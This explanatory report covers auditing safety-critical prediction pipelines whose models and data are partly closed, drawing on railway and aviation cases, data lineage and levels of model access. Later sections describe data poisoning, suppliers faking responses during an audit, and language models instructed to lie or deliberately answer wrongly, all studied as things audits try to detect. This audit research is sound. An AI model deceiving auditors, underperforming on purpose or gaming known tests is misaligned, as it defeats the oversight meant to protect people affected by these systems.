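# Auditing safety-critical prediction systems when not every model and data source can be inspected

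## Prediction pipelines, audits and safety targets

A prediction pipeline processes raw data and feeds it to one or more models to produce a prediction that a person or machine acts on. Railways slow trains when forecasters expect torrential rain, airlines route aircraft around predicted storms, and self-driving cars brake when software identifies a stop sign. A pipeline rarely has a single owner. Public agencies and private firms supply the data, several companies may supply the models, and some of these suppliers will not or cannot let outsiders inspect their part. Auditing the system means judging whether the whole is safe enough to use when some of its parts cannot be inspected.

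### From data to action

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, buys its daily forecasts from MetDesk, a private firm, according to the Met Office (2025). The forecasts drive the Convective Alerting Tool, which follows rainfall by radar and sends regular alerts to the railway's control staff. Before the tool came into use in April 2021, the railway closed large areas as a precaution because it was uncertain where a summer storm would break, Network Rail explained in *Keeping you moving during summer storms* (2024). Staff now slow trains mainly where the tool shows extreme rain. In May 2026, the Japanese operator JR West began testing an AI system that warns controllers when a forecast downpour exceeds operating limits, News On Japan reported in *JR West Tests AI to Warn of Sudden Torrential Rain* (2026).

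A forecasting error can delay passengers through a false alarm or kill them through a missed storm. On 12 August 2020, intense rain washed gravel onto the line near Carmont in Scotland, and a passenger train derailed there at 73 mph, killing three people. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that controllers lacked the information, procedures and training to manage such a storm, so nobody told the driver to slow down. RAIB's *The safe management of weather-related events which affect train operation* (2026) also covers a case from December 2020 in which the forecast worked. The railway imposed a 40 mph limit because of expected rain, but word did not reach drivers properly, and some trains ran at up to 100 mph. An auditor who examined only the forecasting model could not have found this communication failure.

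Many pipelines contain an ensemble, which is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose outputs engineers combine into one prediction or a range of predictions. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a weather ensemble with 62 members. Half are runs of a traditional physics-based system, and half are runs of an AI system built on Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the full ensemble consistently outperforms either half alone.

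### Audit, assurance and the safety case

In an audit, someone independent of a system's makers examines the system, its records or the makers themselves against stated criteria. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe what aerospace expects of audits that check how components work together. The auditor should come from outside, and the work should follow a standard and leave an audit trail. The evidence should come from the level at which the fault would appear, so a claim about the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

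AI audits mostly do not yet cover the full system. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Of the 4,259 documents in their own search, 58 treated integration as central to an audit. About two-thirds of those 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and roughly one in twenty concerned transport. They also point out that a company that assembles a system may be responsible for its failures but have little control over the technology it bought.

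Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An audit is an activity meant to help establish that confidence by supplying part of the evidence. Tests, design analysis and experience in service supply more.

In practice, "assurance" often means the work as well as the confidence. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting. They describe an audit as a check for non-compliance that focuses on a system's outcomes and usually takes place after deployment. Assurance, in their account, also covers the process behind the outcomes, continues through development and use, and aims at improvement. This distinction probably doesn't fully fit aviation, where audits of integration are part of certification and so take place before an aircraft enters service. But Kim and colleagues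 also call the audit one major element of assurance, which is true across industries.

Auditors can state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. In many industries they give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with "reasonable" being the stronger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, warns that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level does not mean that the safeguards are good.

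A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. The computer scientist John Rushby describes its parts in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). The claims specify the losses to avoid and the tolerable failure rate. The evidence concerns the system and how its makers built it, and the argument consists of the reasons why that evidence justifies the claims. In a large case, a substantiated claim about a subsystem serves as evidence in the case for the whole system. This is a problem when a component is closed, because the operator has to rely on the supplier's claim without seeing what supports it.

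Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only for a particular system, role and environment. A sound safety case for using a flood model on lowland track therefore does not cover using it in a mountain cutting.

### Failure per hour and failure on demand

Deciding whether a system is safe enough requires a target for acceptable risk. Engineers usually treat risk as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood, so a more severe outcome has to be less likely to meet the same target.

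The unit of the target depends on how the system works. An autopilot acts continuously and can fail at any moment, so a rate of failures per hour is suitable. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, so for systems like it engineers count demands, which are occasions when the system must act to prevent harm. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to act correctly on a randomly chosen demand. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands in a year gives the expected number of failures that year.

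IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary between the standard's two scales at one demand a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) |
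|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In an overview, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the standard, considers a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would lengthen the interval to about 800 years. This function would fail once in 80 demands, a probability of 0.0125, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

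A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, which is a specified action such as opening a valve within two seconds when pressure reaches a set value. The function requires the sensor, the logic and the device that acts to all work, so a model on its own has no SIL.

The levels also cover failures that do not come from wear. The IEC separates random hardware failures, caused by degradation, from systematic failures, caused by mistakes in specification, software or maintenance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of them primarily to the specification. More than 60% of the failures were present before the equipment entered service.

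A prediction model fails systematically. If it mispredicts a certain kind of storm, it will mispredict every storm of that kind. Rushby explains that software still has a failure probability because the circumstances that trigger a fault occur with some probability, even though failure is certain once they do.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's best-known target is a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for a catastrophic failure. Rushby shows where such a number could come from. Take an aircraft type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

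100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Now suppose that analysis reveals ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, which makes 100. The requirement is that nobody should anticipate any of them in the entire operational life of the type. Dividing the budget equally gives each one

1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If all 100 were exactly at that limit, the fleet would have about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime on average, so the figure is a ceiling. A larger fleet would reach one expected failure sooner.

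The fleet calculation shows why the number is reasonable, but regulators derived it another way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in an appendix to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024). During the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all those systems combined. Checking that all hazards together stayed under this limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both calculations depend on a guess of 100 conditions and use round powers of ten.

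The target applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to about 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures, such as those that seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins. The FAA says that these numbers are not accident-rate goals. A calculation that meets the 10⁻⁹ target does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can occur. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

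Regulators judge complex software by the quality of its development work because testing is very unlikely to demonstrate failure rates this low. Rushby describes the scheme in DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software in force when he wrote. It had five design assurance levels, from E (lowest) to A (highest). Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, had 66 objectives; Level B, for hazardous failures, had 65; Level C, for major failures, had 57; and Level D had 28. Moving from Level C to Level B added eight objectives while the associated failure rate fell a hundredfold, and Rushby could see no clear reason why the extra objectives should produce that reduction. Integrity levels of this sort set how much care developers must take, but they do not measure how often the product fails.

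### Why an input cannot be inspected

A safety case needs evidence about the data and models used to make a prediction, and an auditor may fail to get it for any of five different reasons.

The simplest reason an input can't be inspected is that it is a trade secret. Aviation has long dealt with this problem. A company that modifies another firm's aircraft may want the original safety assessment, but the holder of the design approval may refuse to release proprietary data. The FAA advises that the modifier might then have to create the assessment itself for the changed parts and the parts they affect. Auditors can sometimes get access to a trade secret through a contract or a regulator.

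Private data are harder to disclose, because the company that holds them may have no right to share them. A firm can waive its own commercial secrecy but not the privacy of a patient whose scans trained a diagnostic model, or of passengers whose phones reveal how crowded a train is.

Sometimes auditors have complete access but too much to inspect. Paterson and colleagues note that a single frame from a standard high-definition camera contains over 6 million values, so one camera recording 25 frames a second produces more than 150 million values every second. The FAA also accepts that, in aircraft with highly integrated systems, engineers may be unable to determine all the states the systems can enter, let alone test them.

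Speed can also prevent a human check, even when the reading is one small number that anyone could understand. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so it would travel 60 metres during a two-second check. An auditor can examine the reading afterwards, but only if somebody stored it.

Often nobody kept the data an audit needs, or the equipment never captured it, and a later inspection cannot recover a measurement that was never made. On 3 November 2025 a London-bound train struck a landslip near Shap Summit in north-west England and derailed. Sensors stood every two metres along the foot of the slope to detect movement. According to RAIB's *Urgent Safety Advice 01/2025* (2025), two of them had recorded slight movement earlier that night, below the 10 mm that would trigger the lowest alert. When the slope gave way, it appears to have buried the sensors too quickly for them to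 measure and transmit the movement, and the debris then blocked their wireless signal. The system was not yet in operational use, so it would not have alerted the control centre in any case, but similar equipment is in use elsewhere on the railway.

Even with white-box access, which is permission to examine a model's internal parameters and computations, an auditor can repeat every calculation and still not understand the result. Conventional software has a detailed specification to compare with the code. Paterson and colleagues explain that machine learning replaces much of that specification with example data. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples, but the parameters contain no statement of the rule the model has learned. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell why heavy rain on one hillside led to a prediction of dry track.

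### An invented example: flood prediction on a railway

In this invented example, a railway uses three models to predict whether each stretch of track will flood. It slows trains if at least two of the models predict a flood.

- The railway's own engineers built the in-house model and can examine all of it.
- An outside supplier sells the second model and keeps it closed. The railway has black-box access, which means that it can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
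- The third model runs on a weather ensemble that the railway buys in as finished forecasts.

The river gauges that feed the pipeline belong to another agency, which maintains them and decides how long to keep their readings.

On this railway, a demand is a real flood on the track. Each model misses one demand in 1,000. A false alarm slows trains unnecessarily and costs money, but it does not count as a failure on demand.

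Suppose the network has 20 such floods a year and relies on a single model. It would miss 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 floods a year, or one every 50 years. Because there is more than one demand a year, the SIL depends on the failure rate per hour. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 0.02 missed floods is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1, even if everything else in the safety function works perfectly, including the message to the driver. On the per-demand scale, which doesn't apply here, one failure in 1,000 demands would sit on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. How much the vote improves on a single model depends on how often the three models miss the same flood.

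## Tracing data from source to prediction

Lineage is the record of where data came from and what people and software did to them at each step. An auditor can use it to trace a prediction back to the measurements behind it. Much of this tracing requires no access to the models, because the auditor can examine what each organisation stored when it received, changed or passed on the data.

### The steps of a data audit

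A data audit starts with a list of the sources of each model's training data and of the data that arrive every day. In the invented example of a railway that predicts floods, the daily sources include river gauges and rainfall forecasts, and the training data include past floods that track workers reported. For each source, the auditor notes who supplied the data and who created them, since these are often different organisations. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from a US think tank, proposes a record for datasets with separate entries for supplier and creator.

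The auditor then records every transformation, even those that look trivial. Suppose a gauge shows that the river is 1.40 metres above the gauge's zero mark. The railway's software adds 41.20 metres, the height of that mark above sea level, and gets a river level of 42.60 metres to compare with the height of the track. If the agency refits the gauge 30 cm higher and nobody updates the software, every later river level will be 30 cm too low. Software may also fill a missing reading with an estimate, which later users can't distinguish from a measurement unless somebody marked it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording such choices in the dataset's documentation so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct them.

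An auditor also has to know which version of each dataset, program and model produced the prediction. Names are unreliable because people reuse and shorten them. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is more reliable because changing even one digit in the file produces a different code. If two organisations calculate the same hash, they almost certainly hold identical files.

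Next, the railway needs to state how good the data must be. This table gives invented figures for one river gauge.

| Property | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close is the reading to the true level? | Within 3 cm |
| Completeness | Are any readings missing? | No gap longer than 30 minutes |
| Timeliness | Does the reading arrive soon enough to use? | Within 10 minutes of measurement |
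| Integrity | Did anything alter the reading after the agency released it? | Hash matches the agency's |

A requirement that a gauge deliver 99% of its readings over a year still allows about 88 hours of missing data, which could include every flood. A limit on the longest gap guards against this better than an average does. Delays also reduce accuracy. If the river is rising by 60 cm an hour, a reading that was accurate when taken but arrives half an hour late is 30 cm too low, ten times the permitted error.

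The railway needs more help from the agency to test some of these requirements than others. It can check completeness and timeliness alone, by noting when each reading arrives. It can check integrity only if the agency publishes a hash of the data. Accuracy is the hardest to test because it requires a second measurement of the same river, so the railway would have to send someone to the gauge, install its own or rely on the agency's calibration records.

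Finally, the railway has to keep enough information to replay a past prediction. It needs the readings the model originally used, because agencies often correct their data later and a replay with corrected data could give a different answer. It also needs the processing software, the model, their settings and any random numbers they used. For the closed model, it can store only the inputs it sent, the outputs it got back and the version number the supplier gave. A replay then depends on whether the supplier can still run the old version.

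### The lineage of one prediction

Suppose the railway slows trains at Mill Bridge at 02:15 one night. The diagram traces that decision back to its sources.

```
02:15  Slow trains at Mill Bridge (two of three models predict a flood)
│
├─ In-house model, version 12: FLOOD
│   ├─ River level at 02:00  ← gauge agency        ■ TRAIL ENDS
│   └─ Track height          ← railway's own survey
│
├─ Supplier's closed model, version 7.2: FLOOD
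│   ├─ River level at 02:00  ← gauge agency        ■ TRAIL ENDS
│   └─ Training data         ← model supplier      ■ TRAIL ENDS
│
└─ Weather-based model, version 5: NO FLOOD
    └─ Rainfall forecast     ← weather service     ■ TRAIL ENDS
```

The railway can trace a prediction back only as far as three other organisations. It has the gauge reading and its time of arrival, but it doesn't know when anyone last calibrated the gauge or cleared debris from it. It has to take the supplier's word that version 7.2 of the model hasn't changed since last month. It has the finished rainfall forecast but none of the satellite or radar observations used to make it.

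Even with these gaps, the diagram shows that two of the three models use the same gauge reading. An auditor who examined only one model would not find this weakness. If the gauge sticks at a low level, both models may miss a flood, and the third cannot slow the trains alone.

### How aviation controls navigation data

Aviation has formal rules for handing data from one organisation to another. An airliner's navigation computer uses a database of routes, airports and terrain. Typically a national authority publishes the data, a data provider compiles them, an avionics manufacturer converts them into the format its equipment reads, and the airline loads them. Aircraft have relied on such databases since the 1970s, but the US regulator had no means of overseeing them until 2005, according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016).

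The FAA's guidance applies DO-200B, a standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2015. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, published an equivalent text as ED-76A and updated it as ED-76B in *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024). The standard covers databases, and regulators are developing separate rules for the data used to train machine-learning models.

Under DO-200B, the data supplier and user agree on data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, timeliness, completeness, format, traceability and an assurance level. Anyone who wants to change the requirements has to coordinate with the organisation receiving the data. The FAA also advises giving companies further along the chain, and possibly the airline, enough notice to review the effect of the change.

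The assurance level sets how much checking the data get during processing, based on how much harm an error could do. Level 1 is the strictest. Level 3 is for routine data whose errors would have no effect on safety, and suppliers don't need the FAA's acceptance to supply it. A supplier may deliver data that meet none of these three levels, but it must label them Level 4, and the airline must decide whether they are good enough. If a supplier processes Level 1 and Level 2 data without keeping them apart, the FAA recommends applying Level 1 checks to all of them. Like the software levels in DO-178B, these levels do not measure how many errors remain.

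Each supplier must have a way to confirm that incoming data are uncorrupted, must protect the data in storage and must give its customers a way to verify what they receive. Every release comes with a statement of known deviations from the agreed requirements, which the airline must review before loading the data. After confirming an error that could affect safety, a supplier has 72 hours to report it to its customers and the FAA.

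Because the databases are vast and change often, the FAA evaluates the supplier's requirements and processes rather than the data. If they are satisfactory, it issues a letter of acceptance. A Type 1 letter covers the process alone, while a Type 2 letter also confirms that the data suit particular equipment. The holder must audit itself against every objective at least once a year. A Type 2 holder that hires another company to process its data must control that company's methods and have access to its records, so an auditor can still examine the subcontracted work.

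A supplier does not have to validate data that come from a state's official publication or from another supplier with a letter, although the FAA recommends checking whenever possible. International aviation rules, not DO-200B, govern the quality of the data that states publish. If a national authority published the wrong height for a radio mast, every company in the chain could copy the error and still comply with DO-200B. The FAA nevertheless holds the end user, usually the airline, ultimately responsible for whether the data are fit for use.

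### Speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian Coast line

Data can also go missing between two computers in the same control centre. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes such a failure in Wales. The line has no conventional lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth radios speed limits to trains, where a screen in the cab shows them to the driver. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

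At Machynlleth, one computer stored the temporary restrictions and passed them to a second, the radio block centre, which sent them to trains. The radio block centre held them in memory that every restart erased. Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October it restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The first computer should then have sent the restrictions again, but it didn't. Before letting trains run again, signallers had to check a display, which marked every restriction with a green flag to show that it was in force.

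Three trains ran over the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth went through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h as it approached a level crossing, but nobody was hurt. Its driver reported a fault with the information on the cab screen, and staff then discovered that the restrictions were not reaching trains.

The display was wrong because the same part of the software uploaded the restrictions to the radio block centre and returned the information showing signallers whether the upload had worked. When that part stopped, the upload failed and the display kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. Automatic checks ran every half second on the communication links at either end, which were both working, but nothing checked the software between them.

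A record that data were sent does not show that they were received. At Machynlleth, even the apparent confirmation was an old copy on the sender's side. Trustworthy confirmation has to come from the data the receiver holds now and return by a route that doesn't depend on the software that sent the data.

The safety evidence did not account for this dependence. The speed limits had to meet SIL 4, but the computer that stored the temporary restrictions met only SIL 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could do so only if the display was independent of the upload, and no specification explicitly required this. One safety requirement was that the display must always agree with the radio block centre, but the relevant test could not show that it would.

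Much of the safety documentation came from a French high-speed signalling project that was still in development. The French project later moved its restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the danger there, but the Welsh line kept the original arrangement. The independent safety assessor had asked to see a full independent assessment of the French version. It accepted a review by the French railway SNCF instead and closed the query before the French version entered service. Simon French, then Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, called many digital systems collections of "black boxes" in a statement that RAIB published with the report, and asked whether anyone really knows how they will interact once connected.

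Investigators could not fully replay the failure. While restoring the service, staff had deleted the database of restrictions, and the system had overwritten its event logs. Little of the original design work could be found, so the supplier had to build a replica and reverse-engineer its own software. The database held each restriction's location in two forms, in kilometres and as a distance from a transponder on the track, and the software failed if their labels did not match. In the laboratory, engineers made the software stop by corrupting one of these labels. Because the original database was gone, RAIB could conclude only that corruption was the probable cause.

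After the incident, staff at first typed in every restriction by hand following a restart and sent out a test train to check them. Under a later procedure, they trigger a second restart, check the upload and verify it with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also confirm daily that the restrictions are going out to trains. RAIB asked for a technical fix that would make these manual checks unnecessary, but its *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) still listed that recommendation as open in June 2023, more than five years after the incident.

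### What datasheets and bills of materials record

The Cambrian project relied on documents about a product that later changed. Anyone who builds on another company's dataset or model runs the same risk, and developers have introduced several kinds of document to reduce it. In 2021, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, suitable uses and maintainer. A model card gives similar information about a model, including its performance and limitations.

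A bill of materials is closer to a machine-readable parts list. Companies already use them for ordinary software, so that when a component has a flaw, they can quickly find every product that contains it. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what one should contain. For a dataset, this includes the origin, collection method, processing steps, a hash and the sensitivity of the contents. For a model, it includes the version, training method, known weaknesses and any earlier model that the developer adapted.

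The G7 list is voluntary. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from other countries also issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to AI software too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation that covers training data and where they came from, but it doesn't specifically require a bill of materials.

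Adoption of AI bills of materials is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson report that the two most common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have begun to cover models and datasets, and that some security companies already sell AI bills of materials. But they find no broad agreement on what these must contain at minimum. They also consider the G7 list a weak baseline, partly because its "minimum elements" are optional and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

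Existing documentation often has large gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 datasets from four public collections and found that very few had more than half of the expected information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used a tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, but information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often sparse or missing. An auditor may therefore learn little about safety from a bill of materials that passes a format check. Both results come from public repositories, and a railway could require fuller documentation from its suppliers by contract.

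Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording missing information as a "known unknown". For the railway that uses flood predictions, the entry for the closed model's training data would state that the supplier declined to disclose that data. An auditor would then know that someone had asked for it, which a blank entry would not show.

Even a full bill of materials lists only a system's components, not its state at a particular moment. The railway would still need its own stored inputs and outputs to establish what happened at Mill Bridge at 02:15.

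### Why complete tracing fails

The amount of data can exceed what people can check. If the railway uses 200 gauges that each report every 15 minutes, it receives 19,200 readings a day, or about 7 million a year. Software can log all of them, but an auditor can investigate only a few and may miss the one bad reading that mattered.

If the railway had ten suppliers and every supplier had ten of its own, tracing back three levels would involve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 organisations, and the railway would have contracts with only the first ten. Information tends to get lost along the way. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the user of a dataset may have no way to learn how it was cleaned or filtered before they obtained it. Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so this information is often unavailable for the most widely used models.

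An operator therefore has to choose which data to trace furthest. It makes sense to follow aviation's assurance levels, which require the most effort where an error would do the most harm. For the railway, that probably means the river gauge data, since two of its three models depend on it.

Even complete records would not be enough, because data can be wrong even when the record of where it came from is correct. Suppose debris jams the gauge at Mill Bridge at 1.40 metres while the river rises to 2.40. The reading arrives on time, its hash matches and the log names the right gauge, but the recorded level is a metre too low. Training data can also be wrong. If a flood recedes overnight before anyone sees it, the railway's records will show dry track, and a model trained on them will classify the conditions that caused the flood as safe.

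In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants false or misleading examples in a model's training data. A hash cannot reveal poisoning that happened before it was calculated. It also cannot reveal later changes if the attacker can replace both the file and its hash, which is one reason to keep signed and tamper-evident records. Researchers found in 2025 that a small number of poisoned documents can change how a large language model behaves. Checking a sample of the data can easily miss so few. If 100 records in a million are false, an auditor who examines 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

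## What an auditor can find by examining a model

Records can show which data reached a model and which version ran, but not whether the model will detect the next flood. To judge that, an auditor has to examine the model's behaviour or internal workings, and the owner decides how much of either the auditor can see.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It reveals some internal information, such as the model's activations (the numbers a neural network calculates between input and output). In their account, white-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the model. The table applies these ideas to a flood model.

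| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Flood" or "no flood" for each input | How often the model is wrong on known cases; which inputs change its answer |
| Scores | The number behind each answer, such as a 93% chance of flooding | How close a case came to the threshold; whether floods follow 93% of such predictions |
| Internal activations | Values calculated between input and output | Whether the model holds information that its answer omits |
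| Parameters | The numbers that training set | Which small change of input would do most to alter the answer; whether retraining exposes hidden behaviour |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Which kinds of storm are missing; which labels are wrong |
| Documents and staff | Test reports, decision records, interviews | Whether the company tested the model as it claims; whether practice matches policy |

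White-box access does not include the last two rows, because an auditor with every parameter may still know nothing about the training data. Access can also be more limited than black-box. The invented railway buys the weather ensemble's forecasts ready-made and can't send the ensemble any inputs, so it can't find out what the ensemble would predict for a worse storm.

Owners can let auditors run any analysis they like on a model without letting them copy its parameters, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests secure test environments that also prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests, since a company that knows the tests can prepare the model for them. It also proposes that auditors count a refusal of access against the company unless the company has a good reason.

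### Trading access for queries and computing power

A supplier that refuses to open a model may still allow more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when extra queries make up for missing access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers. They varied the probe's access to the model, its data (the number of queries) and its computing power (the number of parameters). Access ranged from the model's final answer to its scores and then its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

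The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3. The outputs contain what the auditor needs to calculate the gap, and seeing the hidden layers helped very little with 100 queries and a large probe.

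In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's genuine response to a different input, as a dishonest supplier might during an audit. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute responses that reversed the answer but kept the model's confidence about the same. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

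A probe given only final answers scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. With every layer included, the average was about 0.69, which is still poor, although it includes probes trained on a single query per model. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

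In the third task, the probe was used to detect lies by four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model. These are the average AUROC figures for the largest probe.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
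|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, one hidden layer with 100 transcripts did slightly better than no hidden layers with 3,000, but results varied by model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers did better (0.88 versus 0.85), and on Gemma both scored 0.93. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

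Whether an auditor can substitute one resource for another therefore depends on what the audit is testing. Queries and computing power could replace access in the fairness audit, and queries could partly replace it in lie detection. In the manipulation audit, nothing made up for seeing only the final answer.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where the user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. For probes that used hidden layers, training on more transcripts slightly reduced performance on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes overfit to the old kind.

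### From small classifiers to physical safety

None of these tasks concerns physical harm, and Goyal and colleagues did not test access to parameters or training data. The fairness result probably carries over in part, because the share of floods that a model misses is also an average over its outputs. More test cases should therefore help an auditor estimate that share more than hidden layers would. But an auditor can calculate a fairness gap from the outputs alone, whereas counting missed floods also requires knowing when the track flooded. The invented railway could send its supplier's closed model a million queries and still have only 20 real floods a year to compare the answers with.

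The probes also needed far more training examples than a railway could provide. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained them on more than 1,000 classifiers for which they knew the right answer, and nobody has 1,000 flood models with known faults. The probes' failure on new kinds of lie also suggests that a detector trained on past faults may miss new kinds of fault.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or dependency, then made three flawed copies of each. The first copy understated the risk for a particular group of patients, so that a patient whose risk the original model put at 50% would get 27%. The second reversed the effect of a risk factor, often a well-established one such as age. The third had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value.

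OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, seeing only their predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on models with a planted flaw. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversal. Liu and Yang also gave it the parameters of two neural networks, but this hardly improved the accuracy of its descriptions.

This result is encouraging for black-box audits of safety-critical models, but the test was fairly easy. The flaws were large, the prompt named the three types of problem to look for, and a script written for the task found all 24 flaws. The understated groups held 6% to 13% of patients, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch a flaw in a flood model that fails in one storm out of 10,000.

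GPT-6 Astra also raised many minor or false alarms. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model's predictions. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the models without planted flaws. An auditor can test each report with further queries, so a long list takes time to check but need not mislead anyone.

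### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

In 2024, outside audits of the leading companies' AI systems relied mainly on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues argued was not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the results depend partly on the auditor's guess about which ones matter. Black-box tests do not separate the model from the filters around it, which makes a fault harder to trace. They can also miss failures that ordinary test cases never trigger. An auditor with access to the parameters can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure instead of searching for them by trial and error.

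Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the necessary minimum. They pointed out that its evidence comes from the system under audit itself and that the method works on any kind of model. Calling it a necessary minimum is compatible with the view that black-box access is not enough.

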